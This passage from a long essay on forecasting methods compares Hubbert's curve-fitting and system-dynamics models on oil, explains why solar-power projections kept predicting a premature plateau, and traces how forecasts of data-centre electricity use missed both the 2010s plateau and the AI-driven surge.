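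Geologic analogy was closer to the truth than the fitted curve in 1970, 1980 and 1990. Its 1970 estimate was nearly exact only because it was rising and happened to be passing the true value. It then overshot by up to 32%. The method extrapolated past improvements in recovery to 73% of the oil in place, when the true limit was about 60%, and it responded slowly to falling yields. It finally settled 12% too high, at roughly the amount the industry could have recovered if synthetic fuels had not displaced oil. Some of that final error therefore depends on whether the true value is defined as the oil actually produced or the oil that could have been recovered.

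### The American version

*Modeling the Estimation of Petroleum Resources in the United States* (Sterman, Richardson and Davidsen, 1987) repeated the experiment with a model of the lower 48 states. The model starts in 1870 with 550 billion barrels in the ground, of which technology can recover at most half. Economic growth and the price of imported oil are external inputs. Simulated production peaks in 1968, two years before the real peak, and the industry eventually extracts 228 billion barrels. The table gives the estimates of that total in billions of barrels.

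| Data up to | Hubbert's method | Geologic analogy |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 200 | 194 |
| 1950 | 155 | 417 |
| 1960 | 165 | 501 |
| 1970 | 170 | 384 |
| 1980 | 185 | 324 |
| 1990 | 207 | 315 |
| 2000 | 213 | 289 |

The estimate from geologic analogy peaked at more than twice the true total, much as the Survey's real estimates had. In 1960 the method projected that unexplored areas would yield four times as much as new drilling actually yielded, and that recovery would reach 55%, up from about 30% at the time.

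Hubbert's method did better, but its estimates were too low, whereas the world experiment's were too high. With data up to 1955, it gave 165 billion barrels, 28% too low, with a 99% confidence interval of 152 to 181 billion. The true total was far above this interval, which was calculated as if the logistic curve were correct. Sterman and colleagues attribute the low estimates partly to the Great Depression, when discoveries slowed for economic reasons and the slowdown was fitted as if it were depletion. The logistic curve also did not account for later improvements in recovery.

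They concluded that Hubbert's accuracy "was no fluke", and noted that the simulated estimate for 1955 matched his 1956 range of 150 to 200 billion barrels. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hubbert took that range from geologists and did not fit a logistic curve until 1962. The experiment does support his later fitted estimates, which also fell within that range.

The American model also contains a warning sign that production figures lack. In Davidsen, Sterman and Richardson (1987), *A Petroleum Life Cycle Model for the United States with Endogenous Technology*, the fraction of oil that companies can discover starts to grow more slowly in 1931, 37 years before production peaks. Until then, reserves and long delays hide the change. Nobody in 1931 could have measured that fraction, but a related figure was available, the amount of oil discovered per foot of exploratory drilling.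 The actual American figure fell from a high of 276 barrels in the late 1930s to about 35 in 1965, while production was still rising. Hubbert pointed out the decline in 1962, but the Survey went on assuming until 1965 that future yields would match past ones.

### How far the simulations support the method

Synthetic data let a researcher score a forecast immediately and trace each error to its cause. The score applies only to industries that behave like the simulated one. Both models had features that favour an S-curve: a fixed stock of oil, a cap on the share that technology could recover, and a single long rise and fall. Cumulative discoveries therefore have to level off, and an S-curve fitted late enough will identify that level.

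The test could still have failed, because neither model produces a logistic curve. In the simulation, world production falls faster than it rose, and American production falls more slowly than it rose. The logistic fit nonetheless came close to the right total, which suggests that it can give a good estimate despite some asymmetry once depletion dominates the data.

Both experiments also used perfect measurements and left the effect of measurement errors, which can ruin an early logistic fit, to later research. Each simulated only one history. The fitted total started too high in the world model and too low in the American one before approaching the true value, so a forecaster cannot correct the estimate by always adjusting it in the same direction.

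The twenty-year rule is also circular, because applying it requires knowing the date of the peak. The experiments scored only the estimated total, although most users of Hubbert's method want to know when the peak will occur.

### The record on real oil fields

Sorrell and Speirs reviewed how curve fitting had performed on real data, as part of a British assessment of whether world oil production was about to peak. The logistic curve fits US production unusually well. It often fits output from other regions poorly, perhaps because fewer fields contribute to the total and their individual ups and downs do not average out.

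One problem is that the curve is symmetric. Adam Brandt examined 74 oil regions past their peak and found that production had risen faster than it fell in over 90% of them. The median rate of growth was 7.8% a year, and the median rate of decline was 2.6%. A Gompertz curve allows for a slower decline. But when C. L. Moore fitted one in 1962 to the same American production data Hubbert used, it fit about as well as Hubbert's curve and gave an estimate of total production almost twice as large.

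Reserve growth also distorts discovery data. Companies usually estimate a field's size cautiously at first, then raise the estimate for years as they drill more wells and find new reservoirs. Recent discoveries therefore look smaller than they will prove to be, and a curve fitted to the uncorrected figures bends too early and gives too low a total.

Each new oil province also adds an S-curve that cannot be predicted from a curve fitted to the old ones. By 2007 the United States had produced about 197 billion barrels of crude oil, 21% more than Hubbert's last estimate of everything it would ever produce. Much of the later oil came from deep water in the Gulf of Mexico. Simple curves also leave out politics and prices, which affect output.

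Sorrell and Speirs judged that these weaknesses usually lead to estimates that are too low, and had probably made forecasts of oil supply too pessimistic. In one prominent example, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère used a bell-shaped curve in 1998 to forecast that world production would peak shortly after 2000 and then decline irreversibly, but it was still growing well over a decade later. Sorrell and Speirs advised forecasters to use several methods, to analyse small and geologically uniform regions separately, and to publish much wider ranges of estimates. They did not recommend abandoning curve fitting.

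### The shale reversal

American production fell for 38 years after 1970, to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008. Then companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which uses high-pressure fluid to crack dense rock such as shale, and extracted oil that had been too expensive to reach. Deming reports that output passed the 1970 peak in 2018, at 4.0 billion barrels, and reached 4.5 billion in 2019. Output dipped during the pandemic, then set new records. The US Energy Information Administration put it at 13.2 million barrels a day in 2024, or about 4.8 billion for the year.

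The 2019 figure was more than 13 times the value on Hubbert's main curve for that year and more than six times the value on his higher curve. Cumulative production had reached 239 billion barrels by 2021, though that total includes Alaska, which his forecast did not cover.

Deming considers the theory unsound from the start, because Hubbert admitted that production could pass through several maxima but forecast from a curve with only one. Hubbert's own paper included a counterexample in Illinois, where output peaked in the years before the First World War, declined for decades, and climbed to a much higher peak in 1940 after prospectors began using seismographs to look for oil beneath the state's glacial deposits. Hubbert expected a third cycle there. His example of a state in steady decline was Ohio, which had peaked around 1896. In 2019 Ohio produced over 27 million barrels, more than in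 the 1890s.

Deming's criticism applies more to Hubbert's long-run forecast than to his date for the peak. Hubbert deserves credit for detecting the first regime change, because he predicted the end of growth 14 years ahead and the decline that followed lasted almost four decades. But he defined reserves as oil "producible by methods now in use" and allowed only modestly for better methods. Shale production went beyond those limits, so his curve completely missed the second regime change, the renewed growth after 2008.

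The structural model also underestimated later production, even though its feedback loops included technology and price. Sterman and colleagues projected that America would produce about 0.74 billion barrels in 2020, with almost no exploration and almost no oil left to find. Actual production that year was more than five times as high. Their figure is close to what Hubbert's higher curve implies, so the extra detail made little difference to the long-run forecast.

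The model's limits on technology explain much of this. Research can raise the share of oil that companies recover, but never above 50% of the original 550 billion barrels, and each further gain costs more than the last. Shale drilling opened up a resource that the model did not represent. High prices in the model instead encourage synthetic fuel, which takes customers away from American wells and hastens their decline. To simulate the shale boom, the modellers would have needed to add a separate stock of shale oil, with its own costs and rate of technical progress, and guess when drilling it would become profitable.

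The American model was already underestimating production before shale. In *Revisiting Classic Energy Models for Evolutionary System Insights*, Forrest compared the models' projections with what happened over the following two decades. The American model tracked production well until about 1990, but its projection for 2000 was 1.7 billion barrels, about 30% below the actual 2.5 billion. It had assumed an oil price of about $30 a barrel, twice the actual price of about $15, both in 1982 dollars. The higher price should have made the projection too high, so the error in the rest of the model was larger than 30%. Forrest suspects that the error came from assuming diminishing returns to research, because computers had greatly improved the processing of seismic data.

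## Solar power: structural models that forecast a slowdown too early

Solar power forecasts are the strongest case against structural models. For about twenty years, energy models repeatedly showed growth levelling off almost immediately, although modellers had new data every year to correct them. This was a larger error than that of the American oil model, which missed one new technology in one country.

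The best-known projections come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries. Each autumn, its *World Energy Outlook* presents several scenarios computed from assumptions about policies, prices and technology. Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* describes a chart by Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, that compares the main scenarios with the solar capacity actually added worldwide each year from 2002. Koomey points out in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest figures but kept the trend after that roughly flat.

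In early 2016, the agency projected that the world would add 50 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) of solar capacity a year, about as much as in 2015, according to Pulse Ghana. By 2018, annual additions had doubled to about 100 GW. The main scenario in that year's outlook projected that they would fall to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The agency counted 605 GW of additions in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). That is 12 times the 2016 projection and almost seven times the 2018 outlook's figure for 2035. In *Predicting Solar*, the blogger Cremieux interprets the 2026 outlook as another forecast of flat additions, at about 600 GW a year until 2040.

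Commercial analysts made similar errors. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecast that annual installations would reach at most 120 to 125 GW through 2024. The industry passed that level before 2022, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The IEA's models were much better at forecasting quantities that change more slowly. A study of every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022, summarised by pv magazine, found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while most solar projections were far too low.

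### How the models produced a plateau

Solar panels became cheaper as factories made more of them. Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, describes this pattern: cost falls by a fixed fraction with each doubling of cumulative production. With c for cost, x for cumulative production, and c₀ and x₀ for their starting values:

c = c₀(x/x₀)^(−b)

Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Kizhakedath (2026), in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*, reports figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) that give a rough value for solar plants. Between 2010 and 2025 the cost of building one fell by 88%, and world capacity rose from about 40 GW to 2,393 GW. With installed capacity standing in for cumulative production,

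doublings = log₂(2,393/40) = 5.9

cost after each doubling = 0.12^(1/5.9) = 0.70 of the cost before it

Costs therefore fell by about 30% per doubling, and if the rule holds they will fall by another 30% by the time capacity reaches 4,786 GW. How soon that happens depends on how fast capacity grows. It grew by 31% a year over those 15 years, fast enough to double every 2.5 years and cut costs by 13% a year. At 15% growth, capacity would take five years to double and costs would fall by only 7% a year.

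Many energy models include Wright's law in a reinforcing loop, where cheaper panels lead to more deployment, which lowers their cost further. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) explains why modellers restrain this loop. Its main examples are integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together and inform the UN's climate reports. These models calculate the best mix of technologies, and many assume perfect knowledge of future costs. Without limits, they would project solar power growing faster than any real industry could build it.

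Modellers therefore add a floor below which the cost of solar can never fall, and a cap on how fast deployment can grow. If costs fall 30% per doubling, a floor at half of today's cost would end the decline, and the reinforcing loop, after about two doublings. The cap also keeps costs high, because slower growth means slower learning. Way and colleagues found that real costs had repeatedly fallen below the floors in published models, and they know of no evidence that such floors exist. They accept that there is some limit to how fast deployment can grow, but think it is hard to know what that limit is. Both assumptions lead the models to forecast less solar power at a higher cost.

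The electricity grid is another limit. Solar plants in a region all produce most around midday, so each new plant lowers the value of the others' output. A modeller can represent this by capping solar's share of the electricity supply or by adding a cost that rises with that share. The pv magazine article *IEA warns global solar growth may plateau at 540 GW annually* (2025) reported that integration problems were the main reason annual additions stalled at about 540 GW in the 2025 outlook's existing-policies scenario. The policy assumption also flattens growth, because a scenario limited to existing laws contains no replacement for a subsidy that expires, even if governments have renewed it many times.

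The effect on projected costs was large. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections that nine modelling teams had contributed to a comparison project called AMPERE. In these projections, the cost of building a solar plant fell by an average of 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and by less than 6% a year in every one. The actual cost fell by 15% a year, or 80% over the decade, compared with 23% in the average projection. AMPERE reported the projections in 2014, when several years of the actual decline were already on record.

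### Whether a scenario can be wrong

The IEA usually replies that each scenario in the outlook shows what would follow from a given set of policies and is not a forecast. If governments later adopt stronger policies, a higher outcome does not show that the calculation was wrong. This defence has some merit, since China, India and many other countries expanded their support for solar power after the agency published its projections.

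But policy cannot explain the whole error. Way and colleagues also compared actual solar costs with the IEA's most favourable projections, which assumed aggressive climate policy and rapid technical progress. The projected costs were still consistently too high. A model with generous policy assumptions should get costs roughly right, so this part of the error lies in the model.

The agency also publishes explicit forecasts in a separate annual report on renewables. Cremieux calculates that a simple rule, which combines the year's installations so far with the past trend, would have had half the error of the IEA's estimates. The rule was still off by 21% on average, and the calculation comes from a blog post written in under an hour, so the ratio is approximate. But a consistent bias over two decades is hard to attribute to policy changes the agency could not have foreseen. After ten years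 of governments strengthening their policies, a forecaster could have assumed by default that they would continue to do so.

### Testing cost trends on past data

Statistical forecasters start from the historical trend and ask how wrong such trends have been. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assembled cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement, from transistors to Japanese beer. Their model is a random walk with drift:

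y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change and n is a random shock. A shock in one year shifts the starting point for every later year, so errors accumulate. For each past date, Farmer and Lafond estimated μ from the five most recent yearly changes and projected the cost forward at that rate. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, and compared them with the actual costs.

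They also derived how large the errors should be. With m yearly changes used to estimate the trend and a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

in units of the technology's yearly variance. The τ term comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend. With m = 5, the result is 2.4 for one year ahead and 60 for ten years ahead. Real squared errors were about twice as large, because a faster or slower year tends to have similar neighbours. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with one extra parameter, the formula matched the errors at nearly all horizons, though they had chosen the parameter's value for that purpose. The forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast.

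For solar panels, they started from a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013 and a decline of about 10% a year. Their central forecast for 2026 is $0.22 per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about 4 cents to $1.25. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) quotes average prices of €0.114 in Europe in September and $0.385 in the United States in October, shortly before new import restrictions. Both prices fall within the range, but the range is so wide that this is only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

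Way and colleagues used a version of Wright's law with similar error estimates. In roughly 6,000 earlier test forecasts for 50 technologies, the actual errors had closely matched the estimated ones up to 20 years ahead. When they applied the method to solar power, most later costs fell within its 95% range. They also cite a 2010 forecast, based on a simpler version of Wright's law, that predicted 2020 solar costs far more accurately than any IEA or integrated assessment projection of the time.

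*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production, was only slightly more accurate than an exponential trend in time. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. This is expected, because when production grows exponentially, Wright's law also predicts an exponential fall in cost. The methods diverge only when production growth changes, so the choice between them matters most then.

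These tests are strong evidence about costs but not about deployment. For their solar test, Way and colleagues supplied the capacity actually built after each forecast date. For future forecasts, they chose S-shaped deployment scenarios themselves. Forecasters therefore can't use Wright's law to tell when installations are about to slow. Farmer and Lafond also used the full cost record to select technologies, which excluded those that had stopped improving or never started. Nuclear power, whose costs rose, was one of the 13 they dropped. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how well a trend forecaster would notice that a technology had stopped improving.

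### The fall in installations in 2026

Solar growth has now slowed. Additions grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to the trade association SolarPower Europe, cited in RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*. At the end of November 2026, the research firm BloombergNEF expected the world to install 556 GW that year, 15% less than the 655 GW it counted for 2025. The IEA's count for 2025 was lower, at 605 GW. Such counts often disagree, partly because some measure the direct current that panels can produce and others the alternating current that plants can deliver. De l'Epine (2026) notes this confusion in a market review for an IEA research programme.

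China accounts for the whole decline. BloombergNEF expected installations there to fall from 383 GW in 2025 to 243 GW in 2026, while the rest of the world grew by about 15%, from 272 GW to 313 GW. In June 2025 China replaced fixed payments for new solar plants with competitive auctions, and developers rushed to finish projects before the change, which raised the 2025 total and left fewer projects for 2026. Averaging the two years removes much of this effect and gives 313 GW a year for China, slightly less than the 2024 figure of about 327 GW implied by the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*. On that measure, Chinese installations stopped growing but did not collapse.

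Analysts disagree about what caused the fall. The consultancy GlobalData attributes it to policy changes in a few large markets and sees no weakening in solar's fundamentals, according to pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026). IRENA's director-general, Francesco La Camera, told Reuters that the main cause was a lack of grid capacity. In the first half of 2026, China curtailed, or turned away, enough clean electricity to power Mexico for a year, according to Daily Sabah's *World to add less clean energy capacity for 1st time*. Curtailment happens when plants produce more than the grid can carry or customers can use. BloombergNEF's analysts also see saturation in major markets, with rising curtailment and low midday prices.

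These explanations are compatible. A fixed payment protects a developer from low midday prices, so a glut has little effect on the decision to build. China's auctions exposed new plants to market prices, and the glut began to discourage investment. In system dynamics terms, the reform strengthened a balancing loop that fixed payments had kept weak, so growth under fixed payments became a poor guide to later growth.

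Extrapolation missed the fall in new solar capacity in 2026. Cremieux's trend rule gave 772 GW, but his estimate from Chinese grid connections up to September was about 515 GW, below the bottom of the rule's range. The IEA's forecast of no growth, at 540 GW, was much closer, but the agency had been forecasting slowdowns too early for two decades.

Forecasts based on specific events were more informative. In October 2025 the IEA cut its forecast for the rest of the decade because of policy changes in China and the United States. Kumar reports in *Global solar additions set for first decline in 2026* that S&P Global's outlook for 2026 forecast the first decline in over a decade and named grid bottlenecks as a central constraint. According to pv magazine's *BNEF flags potential global solar slowdown in 2026 as China cools* (2025), BloombergNEF forecast a drop to 649 GW, citing China's slower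 pace. That drop was under 1%, well within the firm's 10% margin of error, and early in 2025 the firm had expected 753 GW. These warnings came shortly before the global total fell, but after Chinese installations had begun to slow in the second half of 2025. They got the direction right, but BloombergNEF greatly underestimated the size of the fall.

Reliable records of individual projects can give earlier warning. Cremieux tested 13 forecasting rules on the American register of planned power plants. All of them were wrong, but by much less than simply extending the previous year's figure. British planning permissions were useless for this purpose. They implied 17 GW of new solar capacity in 2025, but developers built less than 1 GW.

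One bad year does not establish a regime change. SolarPower Europe expects annual solar installations to start growing again in 2027 and reach 864 GW by 2030. WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026) reports that the IEA forecasts almost 4,800 GW of new renewable capacity from 2026 to 2031, more than three-quarters of it solar. That is a little over 600 GW of solar a year, about the 2025 level. If the IEA is right, solar power has met a rate limit, and its total capacity will keep growing, but linearly, as Kramer and Haigh expected of maturing energy sources.

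### Constraints that growth removes

A modeller can list the obstacles to a technology's growth, such as too few factories, a congested grid or a subsidy about to end. Listing how people will respond to them is much harder, because many of the solutions do not exist yet. A model that includes the obstacles but omits the responses will forecast a slowdown too early.

Suppose a grid can absorb 1,000 GW of solar power and already has 500 GW, and installations follow the logistic equation with r = 0.4. The columns below show yearly additions in GW. The first keeps the grid's limit fixed. In the second, low midday prices attract investment in batteries and power lines, which raises the limit by 20% a year. In the third, the first year's increase arrives a year late.

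| Year | Fixed limit | Rising limit | Rising limit, one year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 96 | 120 | 96 |
| 2 | 85 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 | 68 | 173 | 173 |
| 4 | 51 | 207 | 207 |

In year 0 the grid is half full in every case. A modeller who measures its limit correctly but holds it fixed will forecast that additions are about to decline. If the limit is rising, the modeller will find in year 1 that the grid can take 1,200 GW and is again half full. The new forecast is 120, 115 and 102 GW, which starts higher than the last one but also declines. Repeating this every year produces the pattern in Hoekstra's chart, even though each measurement is accurate.

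Solar power has already outgrown several such limits. In 2021 a shortage of polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, looked like a bottleneck, but manufacturers were already building new plants. By 2026, overcapacity and a price war meant that more than 90% of Chinese manufacturers of solar components were losing money, according to Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026). Cheap midday power now encourages investment in storage, and the world added 108 GW of batteries in 2025, 40% more than the year before.

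Curve fitters who estimated the grid's limit from data also set it too low. Cremieux fitted S-curves to solar's share of electricity across countries and got a ceiling of 6% with data up to 2015, 9% with data up to 2020 and 22% with current data. Each time, the leading country had already passed the estimate. Including such a ceiling would have made ten-year forecasts four to seven times worse. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the solar projections to criticise predictions that AI progress will soon level off.

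Assuming that every obstacle will disappear on time is also a mistake, as the trend rule's 772 GW shows. In early 2024, Jenny Chase of BloombergNEF said in pv magazine's *BloombergNEF says global solar installations could hit 574 GW this year* (2024) that extending current growth eventually covers the whole world with panels, but the feedbacks that will slow it are very hard to predict. De l'Epine expects curtailment to remain a problem until countries adopt storage, stronger grids and other measures that they are now testing. Whether those measures are merely late or stay too small, 2026 will resemble year 1 in the table, where the first and last columns have the same value. The last column, in which growth resumes after a dip, represents late measures, and the first represents measures that stay too small.

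## Electricity use of data centres: a plateau and a new surge

Data centres are buildings full of computers that store data, run websites and, increasingly, train and run AI. In the United States, their electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005, had almost stopped growing by the early 2010s, and then nearly tripled by 2023. Official projections missed both the slowdown and the surge, although they came from detailed structural models. Data-centre modellers mostly forecast that the existing trend would continue, whereas solar modellers kept forecasting a slowdown too early.

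### From doubling to a plateau

Koomey (2011), in *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010*, estimates that American data centres used 28 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2000 and 56 TWh in 2005. Most of the growth came from a doubling in the number of ordinary servers, the computers that do a data centre's work.

In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported to Congress on the growth in data centre electricity use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (2008) estimates use at 61 TWh in 2006 and projects that it would nearly double in five years if trends continued. A US Department of Energy fact sheet implies a projection of about 107 TWh for 2011.

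Koomey estimated that actual use in 2010 was between 67 and 86 TWh. At the midpoint, it had grown by 36% in five years. The main error in the forecast was that it assumed too many servers. In February 2007 the market research firm IDC forecast 15.4 million ordinary servers in the United States in 2010, but there were only about 11.5 million. Companies had adopted virtualisation, which lets one physical server do the work of several, and the 2008 financial crisis cut their purchases. One of the EPA's efficiency scenarios overlapped with Koomey's range, but he considered this a coincidence, because the shortfall came mostly from the lower number of servers and much less from the improvements in that scenario.

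Growth then almost stopped. Koomey's *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years* quotes the laboratory's 2016 report, which estimated that US data centres used 70 TWh in 2014, only 4% more than in 2010, and projected 73 TWh for 2020. Server shipments had grown by 15% a year in the early 2000s but by only 3% a year after 2010, and the report assumed that the 3% rate would continue.

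The world total was also nearly flat, rising only from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018, according to Koomey (2020) in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*. That article summarises *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020), which Koomey co-wrote. The study criticised forecasters who extrapolated from demand for data services and claimed that electricity use had doubled in a decade.

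### The surge

By then American use was already climbing again. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues estimate in the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024) that the country's data centres used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of national electricity use. They date the renewed growth to 2017, when the number of servers was rising again and servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel, became common enough to affect the total. Ordinary servers also contributed. They project use of 325 to 580 TWh in 2028.

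The latest official report, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), estimates that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024. Its central forecast is 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh for the later year. Worldwide, data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the 2025 total at 485 TWh and projects 950 TWh for 2030.

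### How a bottom-up model computes demand

The laboratory's reports use a bottom-up model, a structural model that counts equipment and adds up its electricity use. For servers, the calculation is

electricity = servers in use × average power × hours in a year × PUE

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a building's total electricity use divided by the amount its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.5 means that cooling and other overheads add 50%. Average power depends on utilisation, the share of a server's computing capacity in use over the year:

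average power = working power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

Take an invented AI server that draws 7 kilowatts (kW) when working and 2 kW when idle. If it trains models at 80% utilisation, it averages 6 kW. If it answers users' requests at 20% utilisation, because its owner must keep capacity ready for busy hours, it averages 3 kW. With a PUE of 1.14, a million servers answering requests use

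1,000,000 × 3 kW × 8,760 hours × 1.14 = 30 TWh a year

Raising idle power to 3 kW and utilisation to 30% increases the total to 42 TWh with the same number of servers. Neither input is well known. The 2024 report assumed 40% utilisation for such servers, and the 2026 report lowered this to 20% or less on the advice of industry experts, who had little measured data. A smaller change of the same kind, applied to the whole country, adds more than 20% to the 2030 forecast.

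The model treats the number of servers in use as a stock, which shipments increase and retirements reduce. AI servers retire after about five years. But the model has no feedback loops. Future shipments come from market analysts' forecasts, so a congested grid or a higher electricity price does not change them.

### How growth and efficiency can cancel

Computing work in the world's data centres, measured in virtual machines, grew 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while electricity use rose by 6%. Data Center Knowledge reports that the computing equipment alone used 92 TWh in 2010 and 130 TWh in 2018. Together these figures show where the savings came from:

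change in electricity = change in work × change in equipment energy per unit of work × change in PUE

1.06 = 6.5 × 0.217 × 0.75

Work grew by 26% a year and total energy per unit of work fell by 20% a year, so total energy use barely changed (1.26 × 0.80 ≈ 1.01). The table shows how total energy use would change from its 2018 level of 205 TWh at different rates of efficiency gain if work kept growing by 26% a year.

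| Yearly fall in energy per unit of work | TWh after 3 years | TWh after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 210 | 213 |
| 10% | 299 | 384 |
| None | 410 | 651 |

A plateau like this is a balance between fast growth in computing and fast gains in efficiency, so it can end quickly if either changes. Some of the efficiency gains also could not be repeated indefinitely. The figures above imply an average PUE of 1.58 in 2018, and PUE cannot fall below 1. Eliminating all overhead would have offset only two more years of growth in computing work. Virtualisation saves energy by filling idle servers, so its savings run out once the servers are full. Chips can keep improving for longer, and have continued to do so. Smith and colleagues attribute the surge to growth in computing that more than offsets continuing gains in efficiency.

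Data centres' total electricity use can stay flat because efficiency gains offset growth in computing work, or because neither changes. A forecaster needs separate measurements of computing work and efficiency to know whether a plateau is stable.

### Which forecasts signalled the turns

An S-curve would have detected the plateau, but not in advance. A logistic curve fitted to Koomey's 2011 estimates for 2000, 2005 and 2010, using the midpoint for 2010, has a ceiling of 88 TWh. It shows the slowdown but gives 84 TWh for 2014, compared with 70 TWh in the 2016 report. When fitted to that report's revised figures for earlier years, the curve has a ceiling of 72 TWh and gives 71 TWh for 2014. This second curve nearly matches the laboratory's own projection of 73 TWh for 2020, but neither the curve nor the structural model predicted the surge that followed.

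The bottom-up approach gave a better signal of the plateau once new server data became available. In January 2010, IDC forecast almost no growth in the number of servers until 2013, and in 2011 Koomey took this as a sign that electricity use would continue to grow slowly.

No such signal preceded the surge. American use in 2018 was already above the 2016 report's projection for 2020, even though the laboratory had meanwhile lowered its estimate for 2014 from 70 to about 60 TWh. Shehabi and colleagues' estimates for 2018 to 2020 exceeded every scenario in the 2016 report. As with shale oil, the model lacked the stock that would drive the next phase of growth, in this case AI servers. To forecast the surge, the modellers would have needed a separate category for these servers, the power each one draws, and a forecast of how many of them companies would buy. That forecast was the hardest to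 get in 2016, because it depended on what AI would be able to do and how many people would use it.

In the slide presentation *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report*, Shehabi (2025), the laboratory's lead author, lists the main trend behind each report and asks whether it would continue. Neither another doubling by 2011 nor flat use until 2020 occurred. He considers forecasts of three or four years feasible because they can rely on chip orders and construction sites, but calls longer ones "anyone's guess".

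Masanet and colleagues came closest to an early warning. They calculated that the remaining efficiency gains could absorb one more doubling of computing work. Masanet expected that doubling within three to five years, according to Quartz's *How much energy do data centers really use*. At that pace, the gains would have run out by about 2025. In Northwestern University's *Data Centers Use Less Energy Than You Think* (2020), he warned of a "possible sharp rise in energy use later this decade". The warning included a mechanism and a rough date, but it came roughly three years after the upturn in American use that the laboratory later identified.

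The forecasters they criticised may also prove partly right. Some had predicted that the world's data centres would use three or four times as much electricity within a decade, and the IEA's projection of 950 TWh for 2030 is more than four times the 2018 figure. But they had also predicted fast growth for the years when use stayed flat, so their method could not be used to distinguish a plateau from a surge.

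Extrapolation has worked reasonably well since the surge began. Extending the 18% annual growth of 2018 to 2023 gives 208 TWh for 2024, 8% above the latest estimate, and 403 TWh for 2028, well within the laboratory's range. The structural model's inputs are still unstable. Smith and colleagues report that IDC cut some of its forecasts of 2030 AI chip shipments by as much as half but raised its revenue forecasts, because the industry was moving to fewer, more powerful chips. In early 2025 the IEA used a similar method to project about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030, a third less than the laboratory's 649 TWh.

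### Rebound and other feedback loops

Bottom-up models treat a more efficient chip only as a reduction in electricity use, but it also makes computing cheaper, which encourages people to use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. Shehabi says that improvements in GPU efficiency currently go straight into larger AI models.

Whether rebound cancels the saving depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which use rises when cost falls by 1%. For larger changes in cost,

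use is proportional to cost^(−ε)

If a new chip halves both the energy and the total cost of each unit of computing, the effect on electricity use depends on ε. If ε is 0.5, computing use rises by 41% and electricity use falls by 29%. If ε is 1.5, computing use grows to 2.8 times its earlier level and electricity use rises by 41%. The result also depends on how much of the cost is energy. If energy makes up a fifth of the cost and nothing else gets cheaper, halving the energy cuts the total cost by only 10%. With ε at 1.5, computing use then rises by 17% and electricity use falls by 41%. A large rebound therefore usually requires cheaper hardware as well as lower energy use per unit of computing.

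Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, include rebound in a system dynamics framework. John Sterman also led the simulations of the oil industry in the 1980s. The framework is now part of En-ROADS, a climate simulator whose data-centre model Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence in En-ROADS* describes. The model computes electricity use as

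population × output per person × computing per unit of output × energy per unit of computing

Three reinforcing loops can speed up growth. As people use AI, they find new applications for it, which increases use. Experience also lowers the cost of computing, as in Wright's law, and people use more computing when it is cheaper. This is the direct rebound effect. Finally, AI may raise productivity, and a larger economy uses more computing and more energy of every kind. Sterman and Turliuk call this the indirect rebound effect. The simulator's baseline sets it to zero because its size is so uncertain.

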